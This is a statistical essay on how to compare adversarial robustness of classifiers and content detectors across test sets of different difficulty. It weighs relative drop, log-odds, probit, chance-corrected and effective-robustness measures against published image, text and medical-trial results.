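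Selecting items for difficulty can also increase the share of wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image benchmarks built from pictures that models got wrong. A model that correctly recognises a mislabelled picture is marked wrong, so this procedure collects mislabelled pictures along with difficult ones. Human annotators judged about 36% of the labels in one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, to be wrong.

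### One clean accuracy, three relative drops

Suppose that a detector scores 95% on an easy test set and 77% on a hard one. The attack is the one from the margin model, which subtracts 1 from every margin and gives a relative drop of 22% on the easy set. The result on the hard set depends on why accuracy there is 77%:

| Why clean accuracy is 77% | Robust accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Lower mean margin, same spread | 39.7% | 48% |
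| Same mean margin, wider spread | 61.4% | 20% |
| Same margins, 20% wrong labels | 64.4% | 16% |

The first two rows come from the normal curve, with a mean of 0.739 in the first and a standard deviation of 2.23 in the second. The third comes from applying the label-error formula to the easy set's 95% and 74.1%, assuming that the researcher attacks every item and that the errors are random. These numbers are also invented.

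No formula that uses only clean and robust accuracy can correct for all of these causes. Depending on the cause, the same attack can lower accuracy from 77% to 39.7%, 61.4% or 64.4%, but attacks of different strengths could also produce these three results, and the formula could not distinguish the two cases. A correction built for small margins would adjust the first row properly, but in the other two rows it would make the hard set look even more robust than it already does. Changing the scale, for example to log-odds, means assuming one of these explanations in advance.

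Educational testing faced a similar problem. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) explains that the older approach measured a question's difficulty by the share of candidates who answered it correctly, which depends on who took the exam. Item response theory instead estimates up to three parameters for each question: its difficulty, how sharply it distinguishes stronger from weaker candidates, and how easily a candidate can guess the answer. These correspond loosely to the mean margin, the spread of the margins and the guessing floor, but estimating them requires answers from many candidates, and a robustness test often involves only one detector.

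### Image sets with similar clean accuracy

Older experiments with images show that clean accuracy predicts robustness poorly. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered whole data sets in ways that left the pictures recognisable. They increased the contrast of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, by pushing each pixel value towards its minimum or maximum, which they called saturation. They also reduced Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, to outlines. For each version of the data, they trained new networks, once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. They then tested each network on the version it was trained on. The attack could change each pixel only by a fixed maximum amount.

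| Image set | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 0.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, original | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% | 19.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, outlines only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% | 0.7% |

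Saturating the images changed the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks by only about two points. It almost eliminated the relative drop (calculated from the published accuracies) of adversarially trained networks, even though their clean accuracy was 5.5 points lower than on the original photographs. If lower accuracy usually came from small margins, the relative drop should have been larger on the saturated images. The outlines were also harder than the full pictures for ordinarily trained networks, yet robustness was far higher on them too. Ding and colleagues concluded that people choosing a harder data set to test robustness should also ask whether it is harder in the right way.

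Ding and colleagues tested two explanations for the effect of saturation. An attacker has less room to alter a pixel that is already completely black or white, but letting the attack push pixel values beyond the normal range made almost no difference to robust accuracy (79.4% in both cases at saturation level 16). Saturation also moves images from different categories further apart, and robustness tended to rise with this distance. But when they made three versions of a handwritten-digit data set with the same distance between categories, robust accuracy was 91.3%, 94.6% and 98.6%, so distance couldn't be the whole explanation.

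The networks were retrained for every data set, so these results don't show how a single trained detector would perform on two kinds of content. They do show that clean accuracy can't serve as a general measure of how robust a detector can become on a data set.

### Images that resist attack

In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021) selected images while keeping the networks fixed. They downloaded about a million photographs for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and kept the 434,337 that three networks all labelled correctly. They then attacked these images with PGD, a method that adjusts the pixels in small steps to make a network mislabel an image. At the weakest attack setting, only 15,554 images (3.6%) were still labelled correctly by all three networks.

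High robust accuracy for those three networks on the selected images is expected, because Pestana and colleagues chose the images for it. The result for VGG is more informative because they hadn't used that network in the selection. On random samples of 5,000 ordinary ImageNet images, VGG's accuracy fell from 70–72% to below 1% under the same attack. On samples of the resistant images, it fell from about 99% to 54%, so much of the resistance carried over to another network.

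The lower clean accuracy on ordinary images could explain much of this gap. In the normal-margin model, an attack strong enough to lower accuracy from 99.2% to 54.1% would also lower it from 71.8% to about 4%. But Pestana and colleagues also compared the difference between the highest and second-highest category scores, which is the margin when the top category is correct. For ResNet-50, one of the networks used in the selection, the two groups of images overlapped widely, and many ordinary images had larger differences than resistant ones. Resistance must therefore also depend on how far the attack can move the scores of a particular image. Texture may be one factor, since a simple classifier using only texture statistics could tell resistant from ordinary images 75% of the time.

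The choice of images also mattered much more than BaRT, a defence Pestana and colleagues tested that passes each image through a random series of filters. BaRT increased the share of images on which VGG withstood the attack by only 3 to 6 percentage points, on both resistant and ordinary images. Replacing ordinary images with resistant ones increased that share by about 50 points. A defence tested on resistant images could therefore look excellent even if it had little effect.

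### Difficulty and attackability in text

Results on text are similar. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) looked for the items that are easiest to attack in a set of film reviews and a set of tweets labelled by emotion. They called an item attackable if TextFooler, a program that replaces words with synonyms, could change the model's label with only a very small change in meaning. The model's confidence was a weak guide to which items were attackable, although the least confident items should have been the attackable ones if margins determined the outcome. On the film reviews, confidence identified attackable items with an F1 of 0.244, compared with 0.461 for a small neural network trained for the purpose. On the tweets, the scores were 0.457 and 0.516.

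The choice of attack also affects which items are attackable. Raina and Gales ranked items by how much TextFooler had to change them, then did the same for BAE, an attack that uses a language model to choose replacement words. The rank correlations between the two were only 0.03 to 0.17, where 1 means identical rankings. On the film reviews, four attacks each overturned 61% to 85% of the correct labels, depending on the attack and the model, but 96% to 98% of those labels were overturned by at least one of the four. A finding that one kind of content is hard to protect may therefore hold for one attack but not another.

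Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that models kept more of their accuracy on one test set or the other, depending on which words were deleted. They built two small sets of new sentence pairs, 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 without the verbal cues that often give away MNLI's answers, such as "not" and "never" in contradictions. Eight language models scored 98% to 100% on the intact MNLI-style pairs and 93% to 98% on the intact pairs without cues. When the nouns were deleted, all eight kept more of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs. When everything except nouns and verbs was deleted, which also removed the cue words, all seven models tested kept more on the pairs without cues. OLMo 3 7B, for example, kept 73% of its above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs and 54% on the others in the first test, but 59% and 74% in the second.

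These deletions often destroy the meaning, so they are not evasion attacks. In most cases, only one volunteer had checked each item's label. But the same thing could plausibly happen with harmful content. If slurs reveal most of the labels in a hate-speech test set, a detector may score very well on it and withstand changes to every other word, but fail when someone respells the slurs.

Changing the test set can also change which defence works best. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) compared ways of protecting toxicity classifiers on two data sets, Jigsaw and ToxiGen. Suppressing the attention heads (small components of the network) that the attacks exploited worked best on Jigsaw, but augmenting the training data worked better on ToxiGen.

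## Log-odds, probit and chance-corrected scores

Kurita and colleagues' detector lost 53% of its recall on tweets and 35% on Wikipedia comments. Converting the four recall values to log-odds reverses the order. The log-odds of a proportion p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong answer. The log-odds of recall fell by 1.62 on the tweets and by 1.98 on the Wikipedia comments. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about how an attack of constant strength affects test sets of different difficulty.

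### The attack model behind each scale

If we assume that a score is the same on two test sets, we can measure it on one and solve for robust accuracy on the other. This prediction is right only if the attack works in the way that keeps that score constant. In *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this for medical treatments. Each of the usual measures of a treatment's effect has a model of the outcomes under which it isolates the effect from the patient's starting risk.

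The table gives the model for four scales. The last column shows each scale's prediction for a test set with 60% clean accuracy if the same attack lowers accuracy from 95% to 75% on an easier set (invented figures).

| Scale | Score | Constant if the attack | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | A − R | overturns the same share of all items | 40.0% |
| Relative drop | 1 − R/A | overturns each right answer with the same probability | 47.4% |
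| Log-odds | ln(A/(1 − A)) − ln(R/(1 − R)) | subtracts the same amount from margins that follow a logistic curve | 19.1% |
| Probit | Φ⁻¹(A) − Φ⁻¹(R) | subtracts the same amount from margins that follow a normal curve | 23.7% |

The predictions range from 19% to 47%, so choosing a scale can matter more than most of the differences that robustness papers report.

The log-odds condition follows from the shape of the logistic curve, which is bell-shaped like the normal curve but has heavier tails. If margins follow a logistic curve with mean m and a scale of 1, the share above zero is

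A = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

Solving for the mean gives m = ln(A/(1 − A)), the log-odds of clean accuracy. An attack that subtracts s from every margin lowers the mean to m − s, which is the log-odds of robust accuracy. The log-odds therefore fall by s, whatever the clean accuracy.

The probit, Φ⁻¹(p), works the same way for normally distributed margins. It is the point on a standard normal curve below which a proportion p of the distribution lies, so it recovers the mean margin from the accuracy. In both cases the margins must have the same spread on every test set.

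### Equal shifts, unequal spreads and zeros

The normal-margin model from the previous section subtracts 1 from every margin. Its accuracy pairs give these scores:

| Accuracy | Relative drop | Log-odds change | Probit change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% → 74.1% | 22% | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 80% → 43.7% | 45% | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 60% → 22.8% | 62% | 1.63 | 1.00 |

The probit change is exactly 1 each time because the model's margins are normal by assumption. The log-odds changes are similar for the two harder sets and about a sixth larger for the 95% set. The probit and log-odds curves are similar in the middle and differ in the tails, so the choice between them matters most when accuracy is very high or very low. One clean and one robust accuracy per test set are not enough to tell which curve fits better.

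Unequal spread distorts the comparison more. If the margins have a standard deviation of σ, a push of s changes the probit by s/σ. On the previous section's hard set with widely spread margins, accuracy fell only from 60% to 54%, although the attack pushed every item equally far. The probit change there is 0.15 instead of 1, and the log-odds change is 0.25 instead of 1.90. Someone who has the detector's scores for each item can measure the push directly instead of inferring it from accuracy.

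Both scales also fail when robust accuracy is zero, as it can be under a strong adaptive attack. The log-odds of 0 and Φ⁻¹(0) are both minus infinity, so the score is infinite for every test set on which the attack fully succeeds, whether the detector's clean accuracy was 95% or 60%.

A common remedy is to add half an item to the numbers of right and wrong answers, but this makes the score depend on the size of the test set. If accuracy falls from 95% to zero, the adjusted log-odds change is 8.2 on 100 items and 10.5 on 1,000.

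Values close to zero cause a milder form of the same problem. On a 1,000-item test set, robust accuracies of 1% and 0.1% differ by only nine correct answers but by 2.3 in log-odds, which is more than the effect of the attack in the table above.

### Correcting for guessing

If an attack leaves the detector guessing, accuracy stops falling at the guessing rate, written c. The chance-corrected drop divides the loss by the accuracy that the detector had above that rate:

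(A − R)/(A − c)

With two equally common labels, c is 50%. In the earlier coin-flip example, the relative drops from clean accuracies of 95% and 60% were 47% and 17%, but the chance-corrected drops are 45/45 and 10/10, or 100% on both sets. If the attack reduces the model to coin-flipping on only 40% of the items, the chance-corrected drop is 40% on both.

The correction assumes that the detector always classifies a share k of the items correctly and has chance accuracy c on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then A = k + (1 − k)c, which gives k = (A − c)/(1 − c). The chance-corrected drop is the relative drop in k. It stays constant across test sets if the attack reduces accuracy to c on the same proportion of the always-correct items in each set.

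The correction breaks down for adaptive attacks because they can push accuracy far below c. If an attack drives accuracy to zero, the chance-corrected drop is 95/45, or 211%, for a detector that started at 95%, and 60/10, or 600%, for one that started at 60%. Both detectors lost every right answer, but their scores differ by a factor of nearly three because the denominators differ.

Small denominators are a problem even when the detector ends up guessing. Suppose accuracy falls from 52% to 50% on a test set of 500 items (invented figures). The chance-corrected drop is 100%, but the fall is only ten items, and the standard error of the clean accuracy alone is about 2.2 points. The correction therefore works best for attacks that destroy information, on test sets where the detector starts well above chance. If the labels aren't equally common, the researcher must also decide what counts as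 guessing, since always choosing the more common label gives an accuracy above 50%.

### Accuracy averaged over attack strengths

A researcher who tests only one attack strength may happen to choose one that is too weak or too strong to separate the detectors. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, average over many strengths and correct for clean accuracy at the same time. If f(ε) is a network's accuracy at attack strength ε, and the strengths run from 0 to E, their score is

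K = [1/(E × f(0))] × ∫ f(ε) dε, integrated from 0 to E

K is the network's mean accuracy over the whole range of attack strengths, divided by its clean accuracy f(0). A score of 1 means the attack had no effect. Since f(ε)/f(0) is 1 minus the relative drop at strength ε, K is 1 minus the average relative drop. Averaging removes the dependence on a single strength, but K still treats difficulty the same way as the relative drop.

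Kunhardt and colleagues wanted to know whether some kinds of images are inherently harder to protect. They compared MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained three kinds of network: LeNet, a small image-recognition network; ResNet50, a much deeper one; and a simple fully connected network with one hidden layer. For each combination of network and data set they trained 20 copies, with matching random starting weights across the data sets. They then attacked the copies with FGSM, which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error, at nine strengths from 0 to 0.3. The fully trained networks had these mean scores:

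| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| ResNet50 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Fully connected | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Kunhardt and colleagues concluded that networks trained on MNIST are inherently more robust. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table, because it depends on the scale. ResNet50 had a clean accuracy of about 99% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, which puts its mean accuracy over the range of attacks at about 57% and 11%. Its accuracy fell less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, both in percentage points and relative to clean accuracy. In log-odds the fall was larger on MNIST, 4.3 against 3.5, and in probits the two falls were almost equal, at 2.2 and 2.1. These figures are rough, since a full calculation would convert the accuracy at each attack strength before averaging. Even so, a different scale could remove or reverse the result for this network.

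Kunhardt and colleagues warn that their score would be misleading if the data sets had different chance levels. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten categories, so guessing gives 10% accuracy on each. Suppose two networks start at 95% accuracy, one with two categories and the other with ten, and even the weakest attack reduces both to guessing. The first would score about 0.53 and the second about 0.11, although both would be performing at chance. For such cases they recommend d′, a measure from signal detection theory. For a detector with two labels, d′ is the probit of its recall minus the probit of its false-positive rate.

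The range of attack strengths also affects K. Suppose accuracy falls steadily from 80% to 10% as strength rises from 0 to 0.1, then stays at 10% (invented figures). K is 0.56 over the range from 0 to 0.1 but 0.27 over the range from 0 to 0.3. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both use the same attack and the same range.

### The same dispute in medicine

Doctors have to apply clinical trial results to patients whose risk is higher or lower than the participants'. Statisticians have argued for decades about which measure of a treatment's effect carries over to such patients, and the measures they debate correspond closely to robustness scores. The risk difference corresponds to the absolute drop, and the log of the odds ratio to the log-odds change. If a wrong label is the bad outcome, the risk ratio is (1 − R)/(1 − A), the factor by which errors grow. The survival ratio, which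 uses the rates of good outcomes instead, is R/A, or 1 minus the relative drop.

Colnet and colleagues illustrate the choice of measure with drugs that lower blood pressure to prevent strokes. One group of patients had a 1.5% risk of stroke within five years and another had a 20% risk. Treatment multiplied the risk by 0.6 in both groups, so the risk ratio was stable. The risk difference was 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second, and the odds ratio was 0.60 in the first and 0.55 in the second.

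Standard medical guidance assumes that a relative risk usually stays the same when the baseline risk changes. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, notes that the Cochrane Handbook, a manual for systematic reviews, and the GRADE guidelines for judging medical evidence instruct clinicians to combine a patient's own baseline risk with the published relative risk. But the result can exceed 100%. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios* gives the maximum possible risk ratio as 1 divided by the baseline risk. For example, an attack that triples a detector's errors from 5 to 15 per 100 items can't triple them on a test set where the detector already makes 40 errors per 100.

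In 1958, the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed using the risk ratio when a treatment reduces risk and the survival ratio when it increases risk, because a harmful treatment can only affect people who would otherwise have been well. An evasion attack is harmful in this sense, so under her rule the relative drop is the right measure.

Colnet and colleagues imagine a trial in which one group plays a round of Russian roulette and researchers count the deaths after 28 days. The game kills one in six of those who would otherwise have survived. If 5% of the participants would have died anyway, survival falls from 95% to 79.2%, and if 40% would have died anyway, it falls from 60% to 50%. The survival ratio is 5/6 in both cases, but the risk difference shrinks from 15.8 points to 10, and the drop in log-odds shrinks from 1.61 to 0.41. If an attack similarly made a model fail on one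 in six of the examples it had classified correctly, the log-odds scale would make the model look about four times as robust on a test set with 60% clean accuracy as on one with 95%.

*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) sets out two conditions for the survival ratio to stay constant across groups. First, the treatment must never save anyone who would have had the bad outcome without it. Second, whatever makes people susceptible to the treatment must be unrelated to the causes of their baseline risk and equally common in each group. For detectors, an adaptive attack on initially correct items meets the first condition by construction. Small margins violate the second, because they make a detector both more likely to err on ordinary items and easier to attack.

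Supporters of the odds ratio object to all risk ratios. Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, show that if the odds ratio is constant, the risk ratio moves towards 1 as the outcome becomes more common. They also examined 140,620 trials from Cochrane reviews and found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was. The two ratios can give different predictions for the same patient. In a review they cite of hormone treatment for prostate cancer, the pooled odds ratio for death was 0.64 and the pooled risk ratio was 0.75. For a patient with a 10% risk of dying without treatment, the odds ratio implies a risk of 6.6% with treatment and the risk ratio implies 7.5%. A follow-up paper, *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk*, recommends converting odds ratios back to risks only at the end,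 to help readers interpret the results.

Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, reply that this reasoning is circular. The criticism is fair for the derivation, which assumes a constant odds ratio and then finds that the risk ratio varies. This proves only that the two can't both be constant. The trial data don't settle the matter either, because Doi and colleagues analysed trials of unrelated treatments together. A lack of association between the odds ratio and baseline risk across all of them doesn't show that any one treatment has the same odds ratio at different baseline risks. Xiao and colleagues instead examined how both ratios correlated with baseline risk in 20,198 meta-analyses, and rejected the claim that odds ratios are portable.

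Another drawback of the odds ratio is that a detector tested on two topics could have the same log-odds change on each but a smaller one on the combined set. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this effect with a hypothetical trial with 1,100 people in each arm. Among 100 women, treatment lowers the share with a good outcome from 80% to 40%, and among 1,000 men it lowers it from 99.4% to 96.5%. The log-odds change is 1.79 in both groups. Overall, the share falls from 97.6% to 91.4%, a log-odds change of 1.36. The risk difference for a whole population is always the average of the differences in its subgroups, weighted by their size, which is one reason Colnet and colleagues favour it for carrying results from one population to another.

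Critics of the risk difference say that it varies more between groups than the ratios do, partly because it often can't be constant. For example, if a treatment raises one group's risk from 27% to more than 81%, the same increase would take a group that starts at 46% above 100%. *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) answers that such examples depend on describing each group by its baseline risk and don't show that real risk differences vary more. The limit still matters in robustness tests, because large drops are common and a detector can't lose more points than it started with.

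Other researchers doubt that any measure is stable in general. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016) notes that nobody has proposed a generally applicable biological mechanism that would keep the risk difference, risk ratio or odds ratio constant. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, call the constant risk ratio and the constant odds ratio purely empirical assumptions, and propose a model in which patients at moderate risk gain the most. The normal-margin model similarly gives the largest absolute drop at an intermediate clean accuracy. *Clinical dichotomania* (2023) found that neither the risk ratio nor the odds ratio was constant across patients with different baseline risks in a trial of irbesartan, a drug for preventing kidney disease.

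According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials recommend reporting relative and absolute measures together. The equivalent for robustness tests is to publish both clean and robust accuracy, from which readers can calculate any of the scales in this section.

### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Psychologists met the problem in memory experiments. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes a hypothetical study in which people try to recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. Recall is better in the first condition at both times, and it drops by more percentage points in the second condition. This is a statistical interaction, because the effect of time depends on the condition. A researcher might conclude that people forget faster in the second condition.

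Loftus objects that the chance of a right answer only indirectly reflects the quality of the stored information, which is what interests the researcher. Better information makes a right answer more likely, but the same loss of information may reduce the chance of a right answer more at some levels of quality than at others. He draws four possible curves relating quality to the chance of a right answer. The same recall data imply faster forgetting in the second condition on two of the curves, equal forgetting on the third, and slower forgetting on the fourth.

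The only interaction that remains under every increasing curve is a crossover, where the order of the two conditions changes over time or the order of the two times differs between the conditions. Loftus adds that assuming a normal distribution doesn't help unless the exact curve is known, because the S-shaped curve is steeper in the middle than at the ends. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) repeated the warning 33 years later in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, with concrete examples of the wrong conclusions it can prevent.

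Kurita and colleagues' results are an interaction without a crossover. The attack lowered the detector's recall from 0.914 to about 0.59 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.721 to about 0.34 on tweets, so recall was higher on Wikipedia comments both before and after the attack.

| Scale | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 32 points | 38 points |
| Relative drop | 35% | 53% |
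| Log-odds change | 1.98 | 1.62 |
| Probit change | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The attack appears to have done more damage on tweets in the first two rows, but less in the last two. Deciding between these results would take independent evidence about the detector's margins on each set.

With three test sets and three levels of attack, the data can sometimes rule out every common scale even without a crossover. Loftus describes a test for this, called double cancellation. His second numerical example can stand for accuracy on three test sets:

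| Test set | No attack | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Second | 65% | 50% | 45% |
| Third | 55% | 35% | 10% |

No increasing scale makes each attack lower the score by the same amount on all three sets. Suppose one did. The first set scores higher under the weak attack (70%) than the second does with no attack (65%), so on that scale the first set's lead over the second would be greater than the drop from the weak attack. The second set scores higher under the strong attack (45%) than the third does under the weak attack (35%), so its lead over the third would be greater than the extra drop from the strong attack. Together, these mean that the first set's lead over the third would be greater than the full drop from the strong attack, so the first set would score higher under the strong attack than the third does with no attack. But the first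 scores 50% and the third scores 55%.

### A comparison that needs no choice of scale

If one of two test sets has clean accuracy at least as high as the other's, and accuracy at least as low under the same attack, then its accuracy falls by at least as much on every increasing scale.

To prove it, let accuracy fall from A₁ to R₁ on the first set and from A₂ to R₂ on the second, with A₁ ≥ A₂ and R₁ ≤ R₂. Let g be any increasing function of accuracy. Then g(A₁) ≥ g(A₂) and g(R₁) ≤ g(R₂). Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

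g(A₁) − g(R₁) ≥ g(A₂) − g(R₂)

The absolute drop is the difference on the scale g(p) = p, and the log-odds and probit changes are also differences on increasing scales. The relative drop increases with ln A − ln R, the difference for g(p) = ln p, and the growth in errors increases with the difference for g(p) = −ln(1 − p). All five measures therefore agree whenever the rule applies.

The chance-corrected drop satisfies the rule only while robust accuracy stays above the guessing rate. Suppose the guessing rate is 50% and an attack reduces accuracy to zero from 95% on one test set and from 60% on another. The rule requires the fall from 95% to score at least as high as the fall from 60%, but the corrected scores are 211% and 600%. The rule does not cover the attack success rate if the attack also corrects some of the model's errors.

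If one test set scores higher than the other both before and after the attack, either set can show the larger fall, depending on which increasing scale is used. For example, only the fall on Wikipedia comments includes the range from 0.721 to 0.914, and only the fall on tweets includes the range from 0.34 to 0.59. A scale that stretches the upper range enough makes the Wikipedia fall larger, and one that stretches the lower range enough makes the fall on tweets larger. Log-odds and probit stretch values near 1, while the logarithm behind the relative drop stretches values near 0.

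The rule applies to a comparison by Kunhardt and colleagues, who blended each MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph and trained networks to recognise the digit. Clean accuracy was about the same as on plain MNIST, but accuracy fell faster under stronger attacks. ResNet50 scored 0.30 on the blended images and 0.57 on plain digits. Because clean accuracy was nearly equal, a different scale could hardly reverse this result, whereas it could reverse the comparison between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

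In Ding and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 photographs started higher than on the saturated versions (85.4% against 79.9%) and ended lower (43.2% against 79.4%), so its fall is larger on every scale. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on the outlines both started and ended higher than on the original pictures, so the rule doesn't apply. But a scale would make the outlines' fall larger only if it gave their loss of 0.6 points near 87% more weight than the originals' loss of 15.9 points between 65% and 81%, and none of the scales in this section comes close. When the rule doesn't apply, calculating the fall on several scales at least shows whether the conclusion depends on an unusual choice of scale.

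The rule treats the accuracies as exact. Loftus cautions that measured averages can cross even when the true averages don't, so the gaps at the start and the end should be larger than sampling error could explain.

The rule also cannot correct for wrong labels. In an invented example, an attack on every item of a two-class set with 20% wrong labels lowers true accuracy from 95% to 40%. The label-error formula gives a measured fall from 77% to 44%, which is smaller than the true fall on every scale.

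## Robustness relative to other models with the same clean accuracy

Each scale in the previous section assumes something about how an attack lowers accuracy. The alternative is to test many models and measure how far accuracy usually falls from each starting level. A model then counts as robust if it does better than other models with the same clean accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls this "effective robustness" and applies it mainly to natural distribution shifts, where the second test set contains unaltered images from another source, such as newly collected photographs, instead of images altered to deceive a model.

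### Fitting the line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models that sort photographs into ImageNet categories. As reference models they took 78 standard networks, trained on ImageNet without any method meant to improve robustness. They plotted each network as a point, with its accuracy on the ordinary test set on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the shifted set on the vertical axis, both on a log-odds scale. They then fitted a straight line through the points. For any other model, the line predicts a shifted accuracy from its clean accuracy, and effective robustness is the observed value minus the prediction:

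effective robustness = R − β(A)

Here A is clean accuracy, R is accuracy on the shifted or attacked set, and β(A) is the value of R that the line predicts from A, converted from log-odds back to a percentage. If the line has slope a and intercept b, the log-odds of β(A) are a × ln(A/(1 − A)) + b.

Suppose that for reference detectors, the log-odds of accuracy under some attack follows a line against the log-odds of clean accuracy, with slope 1 and intercept −1.5 (invented figures). A clean accuracy of 90% has a log-odds of 2.20, so the line predicts a log-odds of 0.70 under attack, which is an accuracy of 66.8%. A detector whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% is therefore 5.2 percentage points above the line.

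| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Predicted robust accuracy | 66.8% | 34.2% |
| Observed robust accuracy | 72% | 38% |
| Effective robustness | +5.2 points | +3.8 points |
| Relative drop | 20% | 46% |

Both detectors did somewhat better than typical detectors with the same clean accuracy, although the second's relative drop is more than twice the first's. A typical detector that starts at 70% would have lost 51% of its correct answers, and one that starts at 90% would have lost 26%.

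A line with a slope of 1 predicts the same log-odds change at every clean accuracy, as the log-odds scale already assumes. The advantage of using reference models is that we can estimate the slope from data. If the slope is 0.7 or 1.3, the predicted log-odds change depends on the model's clean accuracy, and we couldn't learn that from one model's two accuracies.

The final subtraction is in percentage points, so the choice of scale still matters when comparing the size of two scores. A model that reaches 52% where the line predicts 50% and a model that reaches 99% where it predicts 97% both score 2 points, although the second made two-thirds fewer errors than predicted.

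### Above the line but less accurate

A defence can raise effective robustness while making a model worse on both test sets, if it lowers the shifted accuracy predicted from clean accuracy by more than it lowers the actual shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also define "relative robustness", the shifted accuracy of a model with a defence minus that of the same model without it. This is a different measure from the relative drop, despite the similar name.

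The two scores gave opposite results for adversarial training. Taori and colleagues tested networks on groups of similar video frames and counted a group as correct only if the network labelled every frame correctly. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 4.3 points above the line on one set of videos, but their accuracy was 8.5 points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, point out that mixing a model's answers with random guesses can lift the model above the line. A detector on the invented line with 90% clean accuracy has 66.8% robust accuracy. If coin flips replace half its answers, the two labels are equally common and the attack is a fixed transformation, clean accuracy becomes 70% and robust accuracy 58.4%. The line predicts 34.2% robust accuracy for a detector with 70% clean accuracy, so effective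 robustness is 24 points. Relative robustness is −8.4 points, because the coin flips lowered robust accuracy from 66.8% to 58.4%. Taori and colleagues require a useful defence to score above zero on both measures.

### How well the line fits

The method only works if the reference models lie close to a line. R² measures this fit as the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. Miller and colleagues checked the fit with more than 3,000 trained models, using the probit scale.

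| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A newer collection of similar photographs | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the original collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pre-trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

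On CIFAR-10, older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by its resemblance to stored examples, fell on the same line as modern networks. Training a network for longer or on more images moved it along the line but not above it.

For other shifts, no line fitted well enough to be useful. Models that detected tumours in tissue samples with 95% accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on samples from a new hospital. The line also fitted poorly when Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, with an R² of 0.44. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93. How well clean accuracy predicts the result can thus differ between two similar alterations, so researchers have to check the fit for each one.

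### Why accuracies line up

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) attributes the lines to the similarity of the models. Suppose three models label 60%, 70% and 80% of items correctly, and each gets right everything the weaker ones do. The second model then gets right an additional 10% of the test set, and the third another 10%. If these two groups of items also make up equal shares of the new test set, accuracy there rises by equal steps and the three points lie on a line.

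A large enough shift breaks the pattern. In one of Mania and Sra's examples, the first added group makes up 40% of the new test set and the second is absent. The models then score 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle one 20 points off the line between the other two. Their proof therefore assumes that stronger models get right nearly everything weaker ones do, and that the shift doesn't change the shares of such groups too much.

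Both conditions held reasonably well for 66 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2. In every pair, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 9% of images, and on fewer than 5% for about three-quarters of the pairs. With a shift of that size, perfectly nested models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% can deviate from a line by at most 5.5 points. Mania and Sra constructed three models with independent errors that deviated by 16.3 points under an equally large shift.

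Miller and colleagues offer a different account, based on two bell-shaped clouds of data separated by a linear classifier. The shift brings the clouds closer together by a factor α, multiplies their spread by γ, and moves them in a random direction. When the data have many dimensions, moving them in a random direction hardly affects any particular classifier, so the probit of shifted accuracy is about α/γ times the probit of clean accuracy.

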